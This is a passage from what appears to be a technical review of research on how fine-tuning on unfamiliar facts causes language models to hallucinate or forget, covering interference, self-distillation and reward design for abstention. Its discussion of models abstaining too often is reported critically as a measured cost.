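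Questions about real companies and books suffered more than questions about invented people's universities. This happened because the training data still included the other three question types, with familiar people, so the model kept practicing those but not the real-world questions.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found a similar protective effect for individual facts. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the identifier codes of terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. Of the 43 codes the model already knew, those in the training data were 90% less likely to degrade than those left out, though the sample is small.

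Practice also seems to explain when unfamiliar facts do the most harm. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the examples of one type with examples about unfamiliar people. Accuracy fell slowly at first when they kept the remaining familiar examples, then sharply once unfamiliar ones dominated. Even a few unfamiliar examples caused severe losses when they removed the familiar ones. A small set of unfamiliar facts alone can thus do more damage than a larger set mixed with familiar ones, which fits the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found between training on Unknown facts alone and on the natural mix.

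However, removing the familiar examples leaves only unfamiliar examples of that type and also takes away the model's practice at recalling such facts. Comparing these models with one trained on no examples of the type would show how much each change contributes.

Dang and colleagues also found large losses much earlier in training than Gekhman and colleagues did. After one epoch, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had lost about half its accuracy on the altered type. Part of the difference may be that Gekhman and colleagues defined their early stopping point as the epoch with the best accuracy on similar questions. The invented biographies may also have been easier to disrupt than facts from the original pre-training, which is consistent with the smaller loss with real facts.

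More training can increase errors on other question types. After 20 epochs, when the model had learned nearly all the unfamiliar answers, the loss on the other three types was about 8%, compared with 3% after three epochs. In a separate experiment, Dang and colleagues put the questions into a further round of pre-training and used ten times as much data. Accuracy on the altered type fell from 55–84% to 1–19%. Even then, unfamiliar birth years barely affected accuracy on death years. Universities and majors affected each other by about 20 points, but this was much less clear in the runs with less data.

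### Shared wording matters more than shared meaning

If the errors spread through a general habit of guessing, they should reach other tasks that depend on the same type of fact. Dang and colleagues tested this with 12 reasoning tasks, three for each type of fact. In one task, the model decides whether a person's birth year is odd, and in another, whether two people's majors belong to the same field. They trained 12 models on all the tasks, and for each model, one task used unfamiliar people.

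Accuracy fell by an average of 31 points on the task with unfamiliar people. The average change was close to zero on the other two reasoning tasks, even though all three require the model to recall the same type of fact. Those two tasks had familiar people in training, so practice may again have prevented a drop.

Dang and colleagues report larger losses on plain factual questions than on the other reasoning tasks. That result depends heavily on the questions about majors, where accuracy ranged from 16% to 36% across the 12 models. One of the lowest scores came from a model whose unfamiliar task was about birth years, so some of this variation may be noise.

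They attribute the pattern to errors spreading to questions with similar wording, since plain questions share more phrases with the altered reasoning task than the other reasoning tasks do. To test this, they rewrote each reasoning question in several ways. For example, they rewrote "Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an odd number?" as a slightly shorter question and a roundabout one, both with the same meaning, and as a nearly identical question that asked about even numbers instead. For questions that differed in both wording and meaning, they used other reasoning tasks about the same type of fact.

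| Test question compared with the trained one | Shared wording | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same question form | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording while keeping the meaning cut the loss by about two-thirds, but changing the meaning while keeping the wording similar cut it by only about a tenth. A general tendency to invent would not be this sensitive to phrasing, so the result favors a task-local account.

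The changes in meaning were small, though. Answering whether a year is even instead of odd, or who died later instead of first, still requires the same stored facts. The test shows that wording matters a great deal, but not whether it matters more than a real change of subject, such as from biography to medicine.

### Do the models stop attending to names?

Dang and colleagues propose a mechanism that would explain the role of wording. When a model writes a word, its attention layers determine how much it draws on each earlier word. In "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", only the name distinguishes the question from thousands of others. A model that gives the name too little weight will answer from the rest of the sentence, probably with a plausible major that belongs to someone else. It would likely make the same mistake wherever similar words surround a name.

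The researchers measured attention to the name as the model began to state the fact, and averaged it over the middle and later layers. As the share of unfamiliar people in a type rose, attention to names fell along with accuracy. Both fell faster when the researchers had removed the familiar examples.

To test whether the change in attention caused the errors, they added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their values before fine-tuning. With the penalty, the models lost much less accuracy on the altered type and on the real-world questions. This suggests that changes in the attention layers contribute to the errors.

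The penalty result doesn't show that attention to names matters most. On the real-world questions, accuracy improved with the penalty even though attention to names fell further than it did without the penalty. Dang and colleagues found that the penalty also reduced attention to names in a model trained only on familiar people, probably because such training normally strengthens that attention. That explains the lower attention but not the higher accuracy.

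Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found evidence against the attention account. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people. Within a few hundred training steps, the models lost much of what they had learned about the original people, but their attention patterns changed little. A simple network with no attention layers showed much the same forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues concluded that the new facts were corrupting old ones in the feed-forward layers, which store most of a model's associations. Their models had only 44 million parameters and were trained only on biographies, so larger models may fail differently. But the result shows that a model can lose old facts even when its attention isn't disrupted.

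### Repair with a few familiar facts

Dang and colleagues found that the damage is largely reversible. They fine-tuned a model on unfamiliar people first and familiar people last, a method they call KnownPatch. When familiar examples made up 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate on the invented biographies as one trained only on familiar people, and slightly more accurate on the real-world questions. Mixing the same examples randomly through the training worked less well, so the order mattered. Even 5% at the end clearly improved on the random mix.

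The final examples didn't include the people in the test, so the model wasn't simply relearning the answers. The repair also largely worked for a type of fact that the familiar examples left out. If practice on familiar universities restores accuracy on birth years, the birth years must still have been stored in some form. Gekhman and colleagues instead prevented most of the late decline by replacing the unfamiliar answers in the training data with "I don't know".

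### How quickly the effect fades

Gekhman and colleagues found that the effect on an untrained type of fact was a little over a third of the effect on the trained types. Dang and colleagues found that the proportional loss on real-world questions was between about an eighth and a third of the loss on the altered type, depending on the model. The two designs differ too much for a precise comparison, but in both, the effect was much smaller on even the nearest type of question outside the training set.

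How much performance drops on a question depends on more than its similarity to the new facts. Questions about invented people's death years are more similar to questions about their birth years than questions about real companies and authors are, yet performance on them dropped less because the model had practiced death-year questions with familiar facts. A developer who adds some unfamiliar facts to a broad and mostly familiar training set should therefore expect errors to spread much less than one who fine-tunes only on a narrow set of new facts.

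The errors spread beyond the trained questions to unrelated facts. But a shared question format could explain this, since all the untrained types of fact in these experiments appeared in short factual questions. None of the experiments tested for the errors in long answers or in specialist fields such as medicine and law. The loss on held-out relations therefore shows that the effect can cross from one type of fact to another, which is much narrower than a general disposition to confabulate.

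## Are those errors a habit of making things up or damage to stored facts?

A model that starts getting known facts wrong after fine-tuning may have learned to answer without regard to what it knows, or it may have lost the facts. Only the first would be evidence of a disposition to confabulate. Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations.

The behavioral explanation is Schulman's conjecture that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Kaplan and colleagues take this to predict that training on any unfamiliar facts will do similar damage, whatever the facts look like.

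The capacity explanation is that a model can store only so much, so new facts push out old ones. If this is right, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.

Under the interference explanation, a model stores similar things in overlapping ways, so learning about one changes its answers about the others. The damage should fall mainly on old facts that resemble the new ones. The two explanations could both be true, but they predict different results when researchers separately vary the number of new facts and their resemblance to old ones.

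### Learning without forgetting

In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, learning 8,000 unfamiliar facts alongside 8,000 well-known ones lowered their smallest model's accuracy on other well-known facts by about 15 points. That model was Qwen2.5-1.5B. All the facts came from the same four relations, including the country a place is in and the language of a creative work.

The researchers then repeated the training but updated only some parts of the model, such as the attention layers or the feed-forward layers.

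| What the training updated | Unfamiliar facts learned | Accuracy on old facts not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95% | 78% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
| Two of the three feed-forward matrices | 24% | 88% |
| The third feed-forward matrix | 9% | 92% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| Everything, with self-distillation | 93% | 91% |
| Everything, on known facts only | – | 96% |

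Without self-distillation, the more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it got wrong, whichever part the researchers updated. Attention-only training therefore seems to avoid the 15-point drop because the model learns almost no new facts. The model still learned the task, reaching 95% accuracy on the known training facts. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, updating all the attention weights did not protect the old facts, and the researchers had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix.

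Self-distillation lets a model learn the new facts while keeping most of the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy as a "teacher". They then trained the model on the full mixture, with a penalty for drifting away from the teacher's predictions. Apart from a scaling factor, the quantity that training minimizes is

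$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}\big).$$

Here the task loss is the usual loss for failing to predict the training answer, KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of the KL term. The drop on old facts shrank from 15 points to about 2. Methods that kept the model's weights close to their earlier values, or limited how they could change, did much worse, and the best ended at 83%.

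The penalty can work even when it covers only the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). In a related experiment with invented places, applying it to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens cut the loss from about 10 points to 3, while applying it to 76 random tokens made no difference. The model's ranking of the plausible answers seems to be what needs protecting.

Both remedies also worked on more ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on well-known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the difference between the two remedies is about two questions.

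These results are hard to reconcile with the capacity explanation, because the self-distilled model held nearly all the new facts and nearly all the old ones at once. They are less informative about a habit of answering, because a penalty that keeps a model's outputs from changing would suppress a new habit as well as interference.

Models can run out of storage in other circumstances. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They trained a tiny model, with 6 million parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, which nearly filled it. When they then trained it on Spanish, with a penalty much like self-distillation, its Spanish could improve only if its English got worse. A model trained on far less text improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. A developer who trains a small model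 for a very long time may therefore reach the capacity limit, but Kaplan and colleagues' model evidently had spare capacity.

### A million invented places

Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country, to separate the effect of resemblance to real names from the effect of the number of new facts. They made some names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Other places had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place is in, and the number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

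Every model learned all its new facts and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. But accuracy on real places outside the training data fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, compared with 0 to 4 points at every scale with random identifiers.

The models practiced giving the same kind of unfounded answer to the same kind of question equally often, so a general habit of answering without knowledge should have developed in both cases. Limited storage should also have caused similar losses, since both sets contained the same number of facts.

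The large sets of facts are a weaker test of storage than they seem, though. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts need roughly 8 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold 3 billion bits, so even the largest set would take up well under 1% of its capacity.

Kaplan and colleagues also checked whether the damage increased gradually with the names' resemblance to real ones. They replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers and trained a model on 10,000 facts of each kind. Before this training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

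| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The losses follow the same order as the similarities, as the interference explanation predicts. The form of the answer hardly mattered. In the runs with a million places, the researchers also tried invented country names and random country codes as answers. The loss was 38 to 41 points for name-like places, whatever the answers were, and about 4 points for places with random identifiers.

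The models' internal representations of real places changed in a matching way. They drifted by about 5% early in every run, as the model learned the task. The drift then grew to about 11% with name-like places, but stayed near 5% with random identifiers, or with name-like places and self-distillation.

### How Bergadena changes the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues account for these results with an associative memory, a simplified picture of how a network stores facts. Each subject x has a vector k<sub>x</sub>, called its key, and each possible answer y has a vector u<sub>y</sub>. A single matrix W stores all the facts, and multiplying it by a subject's key retrieves that subject's answer:

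$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x.$$

Here f(x) is the stored answer for x, and s<sub>y</sub>(x) is the score of answer y when someone asks about x. The model gives the answer with the highest score. Real keys overlap, so asking about Milan also retrieves a little of what the matrix stores about similar places. If all the keys were perpendicular to each other, the question would retrieve only what the matrix stores about Milan.

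Suppose the model now learns that Bergadena is in Greece. One step of ordinary training changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top},$$

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each country for Bergadena. The step raises the score of Greece and lowers the scores of the countries the model had been guessing.

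The same matrix also answers questions about Milan. Multiplying the change by Milan's key gives its effect on the score of any country y:

$$u_y^{\top}\,\Delta W\,k_{\text{Milan}} = \eta\;\, u_y^{\top}(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\;\,\rho, \qquad \rho = k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}k_{\text{Milan}}.$$

The part before ρ determines which countries gain and which lose. The overlap ρ determines how much of that change reaches Milan.

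For example, suppose the keys and answer vectors have length 1, the answer vectors are perpendicular, and η is 0.1. Before the step, the model gives Bergadena a 30% chance of being in Italy and a 1% chance of being in Greece. If the overlap ρ is 0.7, the step raises Milan's score for Greece by about 0.07 and lowers its score for Italy by about 0.02, so Italy's lead shrinks by 0.09. After enough such steps, Greece overtakes Italy and the model gives the wrong country for Milan. If the new place is instead a random identifier with an overlap of 0.05, the step shrinks Italy's lead by less than 0.007.

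Thousands of new places push Milan toward many different countries, and most of these pushes cancel. What remains is a random fluctuation, which grows with the sum S of the squared overlaps between Milan and every new place. The chance of losing the fact is then roughly

$$\Pr[\text{forget Milan}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right),$$

where m is Italy's lead before training, d is the number of entries in each vector, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should increase with the number of new facts, their overlap with the old one and the learning rate. It should be less likely for facts with a large lead. This fits another of Kaplan and colleagues' results with real facts, in which accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts that the model had known only unreliably and by about 13 on well-known ones.

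The derivation simplifies a great deal. It treats the whole network as one matrix and assumes that keys stay fixed during training, although the researchers found that the representations of real places moved. It also assumes that answer vectors point in random directions, that every new fact has a different answer, and that none of these is the answer to the old fact. In the experiments, the same countries constantly recurred as answers. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much.

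Even then, it fails for one comparison if we use the similarities in the table above as overlaps. A million identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places can't give more than 10,000, because no overlap exceeds 1. The identifiers should have done more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, while the name-like places caused a drop of 10.3. One possible reason is that the measured similarity includes something common to all place names, whose effects cancel when the new answers are spread evenly over many countries.

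### Overwritten or out of reach?

A model that gives the wrong country for Milan may no longer store the right one, or may store it but fail to retrieve it. Zucchet and colleagues describe the old facts in their small models as overwritten. The models' accuracy on these facts fell quickly, before they had learned much about the new people, and it fell further when they were trained on more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people made the final drop in accuracy smaller but didn't prevent the initial one.

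The rapid decline occurred only when the people in the fine-tuning data were unfamiliar to the model. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its original training data, there was no such decline, and its accuracy on these people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. They also noted that some of the old knowledge survived even when the average loss suggested that the model retained almost nothing about the original people.

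Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, tested how much of such a loss is only a loss of access. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, and split the possible hometowns, employers and other answers in half, one half for each group. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

Accuracy on group A collapsed long before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, even though no one from group A appeared in the training data, and later declined slowly. The recovery means the model still stored many of the facts it had been getting wrong. When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy declined slowly without collapsing.

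Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to what questions have in common. Every question about a hometown looks much like the others, so the keys share a component, and learning about new people pushes all the stored facts in the same direction, toward the new people's answers. The change in the model's scores for an old fact a, at time t in training, then has two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t).$$

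The common part c(t) is the average change over all of group A's facts of the same type, and v<sub>a</sub>(t) is the change specific to fact a. Subtracting the common part removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The common part alone produced a shallower collapse and a recovery. The even spread of answers that prevented the collapse here may also explain why a million identifiers did so little harm in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment.

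A pretrained model behaved similarly. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on new facts only, and tracked its accuracy on real facts it already knew. That accuracy collapsed and then recovered when the new facts assigned random employers, cities and languages to invented people, but it never recovered when the new facts named the manufacturers of real products. The researchers suggest that a product's name is a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so the common shift remains useful and training doesn't reverse it.

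They could still recover most of the lost accuracy on old facts, for both kinds of new facts, by removing the single strongest direction of change from each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

"Damage" is therefore too strong a word for much of this forgetting, though the slow decline seems to involve changes to individual facts. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may have trouble retrieving facts they still store. Such errors aren't confabulations under Kim and colleagues' definition if rewording the question can correct them.

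### A learned shortcut can look like lost knowledge

Some habits could also keep a model from using facts it has stored. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, argue that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts teaches a model to ignore names, much as Dang and colleagues proposed for unfamiliar facts. The model then gives a typical answer, such as "actor" for an obscure person's occupation.

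They proved that this can happen in a model with one attention layer. How firmly it stores a fact depends on how strongly the subject alone points to the answer, a quantity they call salience. The model gets the fact wrong when

$$\text{attention to the subject} \leq \frac{\text{constant}}{\text{salience}}.$$

A small loss of attention to names therefore affects only weakly stored facts, while a larger loss affects well-known facts too. The part of the model that stores the facts doesn't change. Fine-tuning on weakly stored facts reduces attention to names, and fine-tuning on well-known facts counteracts that loss.

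Ghosal and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of three question sets. All the training answers were true. Models trained on the better-known half were 4 to 7 points more accurate than those trained on the lesser-known half, depending on the question set. This result fits the theory but would also fit others, since the experiment doesn't isolate attention as the cause.

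A habit of ignoring names can't explain Kaplan and colleagues' results with invented places. Their models learned the countries of a million places, and they must have used the names to do it because there was no other clue to the answer. Attention-only training on real facts is also evidence against such a habit. This training could change how the smallest model attended to names, and half the training facts were unfamiliar, but the model lost hardly any previously learned facts.

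A more selective habit is harder to rule out. A model might learn to answer without any basis only when a question resembles the unfamiliar ones in its training data. If it were trained on places such as Loc_fcfb46ee, it would make up answers about other codes but still answer correctly about Milan. Training on places such as Bergadena might lead it to make up answers about real cities too, and to do so more often when the invented names were closer to real ones, which is the pattern in the graded test. Dang and colleagues' finding that errors spread mainly through shared wording fits such a habit as well as it fits interference.

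The two explanations predict different mistakes. If interference causes the errors, the wrong country for Milan should tend to be one the model learned for places with similar names. If a selective habit causes them, it could be any plausible country, and the place names in the training data would matter less. Either way, the effect depends closely on what the questions look like, so it is task-local.

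### Why known questions can't settle it

Kaplan and colleagues tested old facts only with questions that the original model could answer. These questions are good for measuring lost knowledge, but they don't test whether the model has become more likely to invent answers to questions it can't answer, which are the main concern of Schulman's conjecture. A model could learn to invent a country for every unfamiliar place and still give the right one for Milan, whose country it had already learned.

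The experiment therefore counts against a strong version of the behavioral explanation, in which the habit is general and also overrides stored facts. It doesn't test the simpler version, in which the habit is general but leaves those facts intact. The model trained on a million random identifiers kept nearly all its old facts, but it was also trained to give a million answers it had no basis for. It may have become much more likely to answer questions about places that don't exist, without becoming less accurate about real ones.

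Comparing it with the model trained only on known facts wouldn't show whether the errors come from a habit of making things up or from damage to stored facts either, unless both models were tested on unknown questions. Neither model's training data included examples of abstention, so both were trained to answer every question.

Gekhman and colleagues found that their model's errors spread to types of fact absent from the training data. Interference could also cause this, so it is weaker evidence than they supposed that the model had learned to answer without a basis in its knowledge. For example, their unfamiliar facts included people's spouses, and learning new names as answers might disturb the model's answers about who founded a company. Kaplan and colleagues haven't shown that this happens, since their test with invented places used only one type of fact.

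In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, replacing the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know" largely prevented the late decline. This result fits both explanations, because the replacement gives the model practice in abstaining and also removes the new facts that would interfere with old ones.

Zucchet and colleagues made the only direct measurement of invention, by testing their models on people who never appeared in the training data. For such a person, the best a model can do is give each university or employer a probability that matches how common it is. The models did this early in training, but once they began to learn facts about particular people, they also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who weren't in the data.

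This happened during the original training, so a model can start inventing details without the fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts that Schulman describes. The likely cause is again overlap between names, since a stranger's name retrieves parts of what the model has stored about other people. The models were still less confident about strangers than about people they had learned about, so they had some signal for telling the two apart. But the biographies always stated a fact where one was expected, and the models had no way to abstain.

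A decisive test would be to ask the models trained on Bergadena and on Loc_fcfb46ee about new invented places and other things that don't exist, and allow "I don't know" as an answer. If both gave that answer less often than the original model did, fine-tuning would have taught them to invent answers, even though one of them had kept nearly all its old facts.

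## How does fine-tuning set a model's response to questions it cannot answer?

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how models respond to questions they can't answer, a case that tests on known facts leave out. They argue that fine-tuning gives a model one fallback response for whatever it doesn't know, and that this response is determined by the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. The model learns to confabulate if those examples come with confident answers, and to abstain if they come with "I don't know".

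This is close to Schulman's conjecture, but it implies that unfamiliar examples aren't harmful in themselves. A developer could even make them useful by changing their answers.

### The best blind guess

A model may eventually memorize the answer to an unfamiliar training example, but it can reduce its training loss much sooner by learning what the answers to such questions tend to be. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess". It is the one set of probabilities that does best over all the unfamiliar examples together:

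$$P_{\text{guess}} = \underset{P}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

The sum runs over the n unfamiliar training examples. The training signal s<sub>i</sub> for example i is a target answer in supervised fine-tuning and a reward function in reinforcement learning. P assigns a probability to every possible response, the loss L measures how poorly P fits one example, and "arg min" picks the P with the lowest total loss. The formula doesn't include the prompts, so P is a single blind guess used for every unfamiliar question.

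In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an example is −log P(s<sub>i</sub>), where s<sub>i</sub> is the target answer. When the model doesn't know the answers to unfamiliar examples, its total loss on them is lowest if P matches each answer's share of those examples. Suppose ten unfamiliar examples ask for the original language of obscure books, and the answers are English six times, French three times and Korean once. The model then minimizes its loss by assigning 60% to English, 30% to French and 10% to Korean for every book. If all ten answers were "I don't know", it would minimize its loss by always answering "I don't know".

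*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a process that could produce such guesses. As a model learned a set of question-answer pairs, its confidence in answering one question with the answer to another in the set kept rising. An invented answer may therefore be one the model learned for a different question.

### Changing only the unfamiliar examples

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They called a question unfamiliar if the original model, prompted with a few solved examples, gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. Half of the training questions were unfamiliar.

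One model was trained on data whose answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The other was trained on data in which the answers to familiar examples were also spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward 25% for each letter, while the second's moved toward 50% B and 50% C.

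The second model must have had some internal signal of how familiar a question was, because it favored B and C only on unfamiliar questions. Ignorance alone wouldn't produce that preference, and if the model had simply learned that those letters were common, it would have favored them on familiar questions too.

The researchers then used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the original model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They trained three models, changing only which questions had "I don't know" as the target answer.

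| Questions labeled "I don't know" | Response to familiar test questions | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly correct answers | More and more wrong answers |
| The unfamiliar ones | Mostly correct answers | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number, regardless of familiarity | A mixture of answers and "I don't know" | Much the same mixture |

The last row is a control in which the abstention labels were arbitrary. That model abstained about as often on questions it could answer as on those it couldn't, for a d′ of about zero. The model learned to abstain selectively only when the labels matched which questions it could answer, so the effect of the examples was not just general caution.

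### What relabeling costs

Gekhman and colleagues ran a similar test on PaLM 2-S. They took a training set that was half Unknown facts and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the relabeling, it answered every question and got 43.0% right.

The two accuracy figures aren't comparable, because one leaves out the questions the model declined to answer. The table gives all outcomes as shares of all test questions.

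| Training data | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, early stopping | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Relabeled, early stopping | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| Original answers, 50 epochs | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Relabeled, 50 epochs | 34% | 21% | 44% |

At early stopping, relabeling removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 right ones per hundred questions. Most users would probably accept that tradeoff, though the model only became less likely to answer and gained no knowledge. The relabeled model still got 38% of its answers wrong, so it was far from abstaining on every question it couldn't answer correctly.

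*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) gives two reasons why relabeling leads to over-refusal. Questions that look alike to the model can be labeled differently, one with a real answer and the other with "I don't know". The model may also become able to answer a question during training while still being trained to decline it. Kang and colleagues' threshold is a further problem because a TriviaQA question that the model got right five times out of 12 counted as unfamiliar, so the relabeled data trained the model to decline it.

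### Longer answers and newer models

In a long answer, a model can fall back on vagueness instead of "I don't know". Kang and colleagues showed this using reward models, which score another model's output during reinforcement learning. A reward model also learns a fallback, rating unfamiliar statements as true if all the unfamiliar examples in its training were true, and as false if they were all false.

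The researchers therefore trained a cautious reward model on text from the same Llama model it was based on. The same things were unfamiliar to both models, so the unfamiliar examples were mostly wrong and had low scores. They compared it with a reward model trained on text from GPT-3.5, which often made correct statements that the Llama model could not check.

| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in film and book plots |
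|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model said only that the show was a series of short films with puppets.

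*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on Qwen 3 4B, using 3,468 general requests and responses written by volunteers. The researchers split each response into separate claims and asked the original model five questions about each factual one. They removed the claims the model couldn't recall consistently, which were about a fifth of the factual claims. They then fine-tuned the model on the shortened responses and asked it for biographies of 500 people.

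The share of claims supported by the evidence rose from 36% with ordinary fine-tuning to 56%. But the model also refused 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. Becker and colleagues call this a more conservative response policy and found that nearly all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinarily fine-tuned model had made things up. The rewriting step could turn a response into a refusal when too little of it was left, so the model may have learned some of this behavior directly from the training data. Another filter, which removed claims to which the model assigned a low probability, raised the supported share to 45% with only three refusals.

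### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the best blind guess is the response with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and let it abstain. With four options and no idea which is right, a guess earns on average

$$\tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac34\cdot(-3) = -1.75.$$

In one version of the experiment abstaining also earned −3, so guessing was better. In the other it earned 0, so abstaining was better. More generally, a model whose answer has a probability p of being right expects 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. If abstaining earns a, answering pays when

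$$p > \frac{3+a}{5}.$$

With a = 0, the model should answer only if it is more than 60% confident. With a = −3, any chance of being right is enough.

The models behaved as this predicts. On familiar questions, both favored the right answer. As questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed more, and the other abstained more. The same happened on TriviaQA, which has no answer options, so a blind guess scores barely more than −3 on average.

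*TruthRL* (2025) found that models soon stopped abstaining almost entirely when abstentions and wrong answers received the same reward, but continued to abstain when a wrong answer received −1 and an abstention received 0.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes gives. Kang and colleagues therefore started from models they had already trained to abstain on 40% or 50% of questions. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues skipped this step in some runs in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026). Their model almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics before reinforcement learning, so the reward had nothing to reinforce and the model didn't learn to abstain.

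The researchers had more success with medical exam questions, which listed "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one earned −1, and abstaining earned a reward *a*, which the researchers varied. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of a correct answer, *p*, is greater than (1 + *a*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence at which answering pays | Granite 3.3 2B abstains | Qwen 3 4B abstains |
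|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen 68%. Granite switched from mostly answering to mostly abstaining as the required confidence rose past its average accuracy. Qwen's average accuracy was above the required confidence in every row, and it never abstained on more than half of the questions.

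Granite abstained too often when abstaining earned a reward of 0.3, declining to answer every question. When abstaining earned 0, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got roughly 70% of those right. Answering those questions would still have earned a higher average reward than abstaining at 0.3. The test had only about 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but other experiments have found the same kind of excessive abstention.

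### The fallback can replace answers the model knows

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of factual questions it nearly always got right and questions it usually got wrong. They set the penalty for errors high enough that answering every question would lose points on average. Ideally, the model would have learned to abstain only on the hard questions.

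Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 1 to below 0.01 in all three runs. It still got 94% to 97% of these questions right when the researchers forced it to answer, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the losses on the hard questions had caused the drop.

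Che and colleagues explain the collapse with a simple model of the decision. Let g be the probability of answering a question and v its log-odds. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and abstaining earns 0. For a single question, training changes v at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = g(1-g)\,\big[(1+\lambda)p - \lambda - \beta\,(v - v_0)\big].$$

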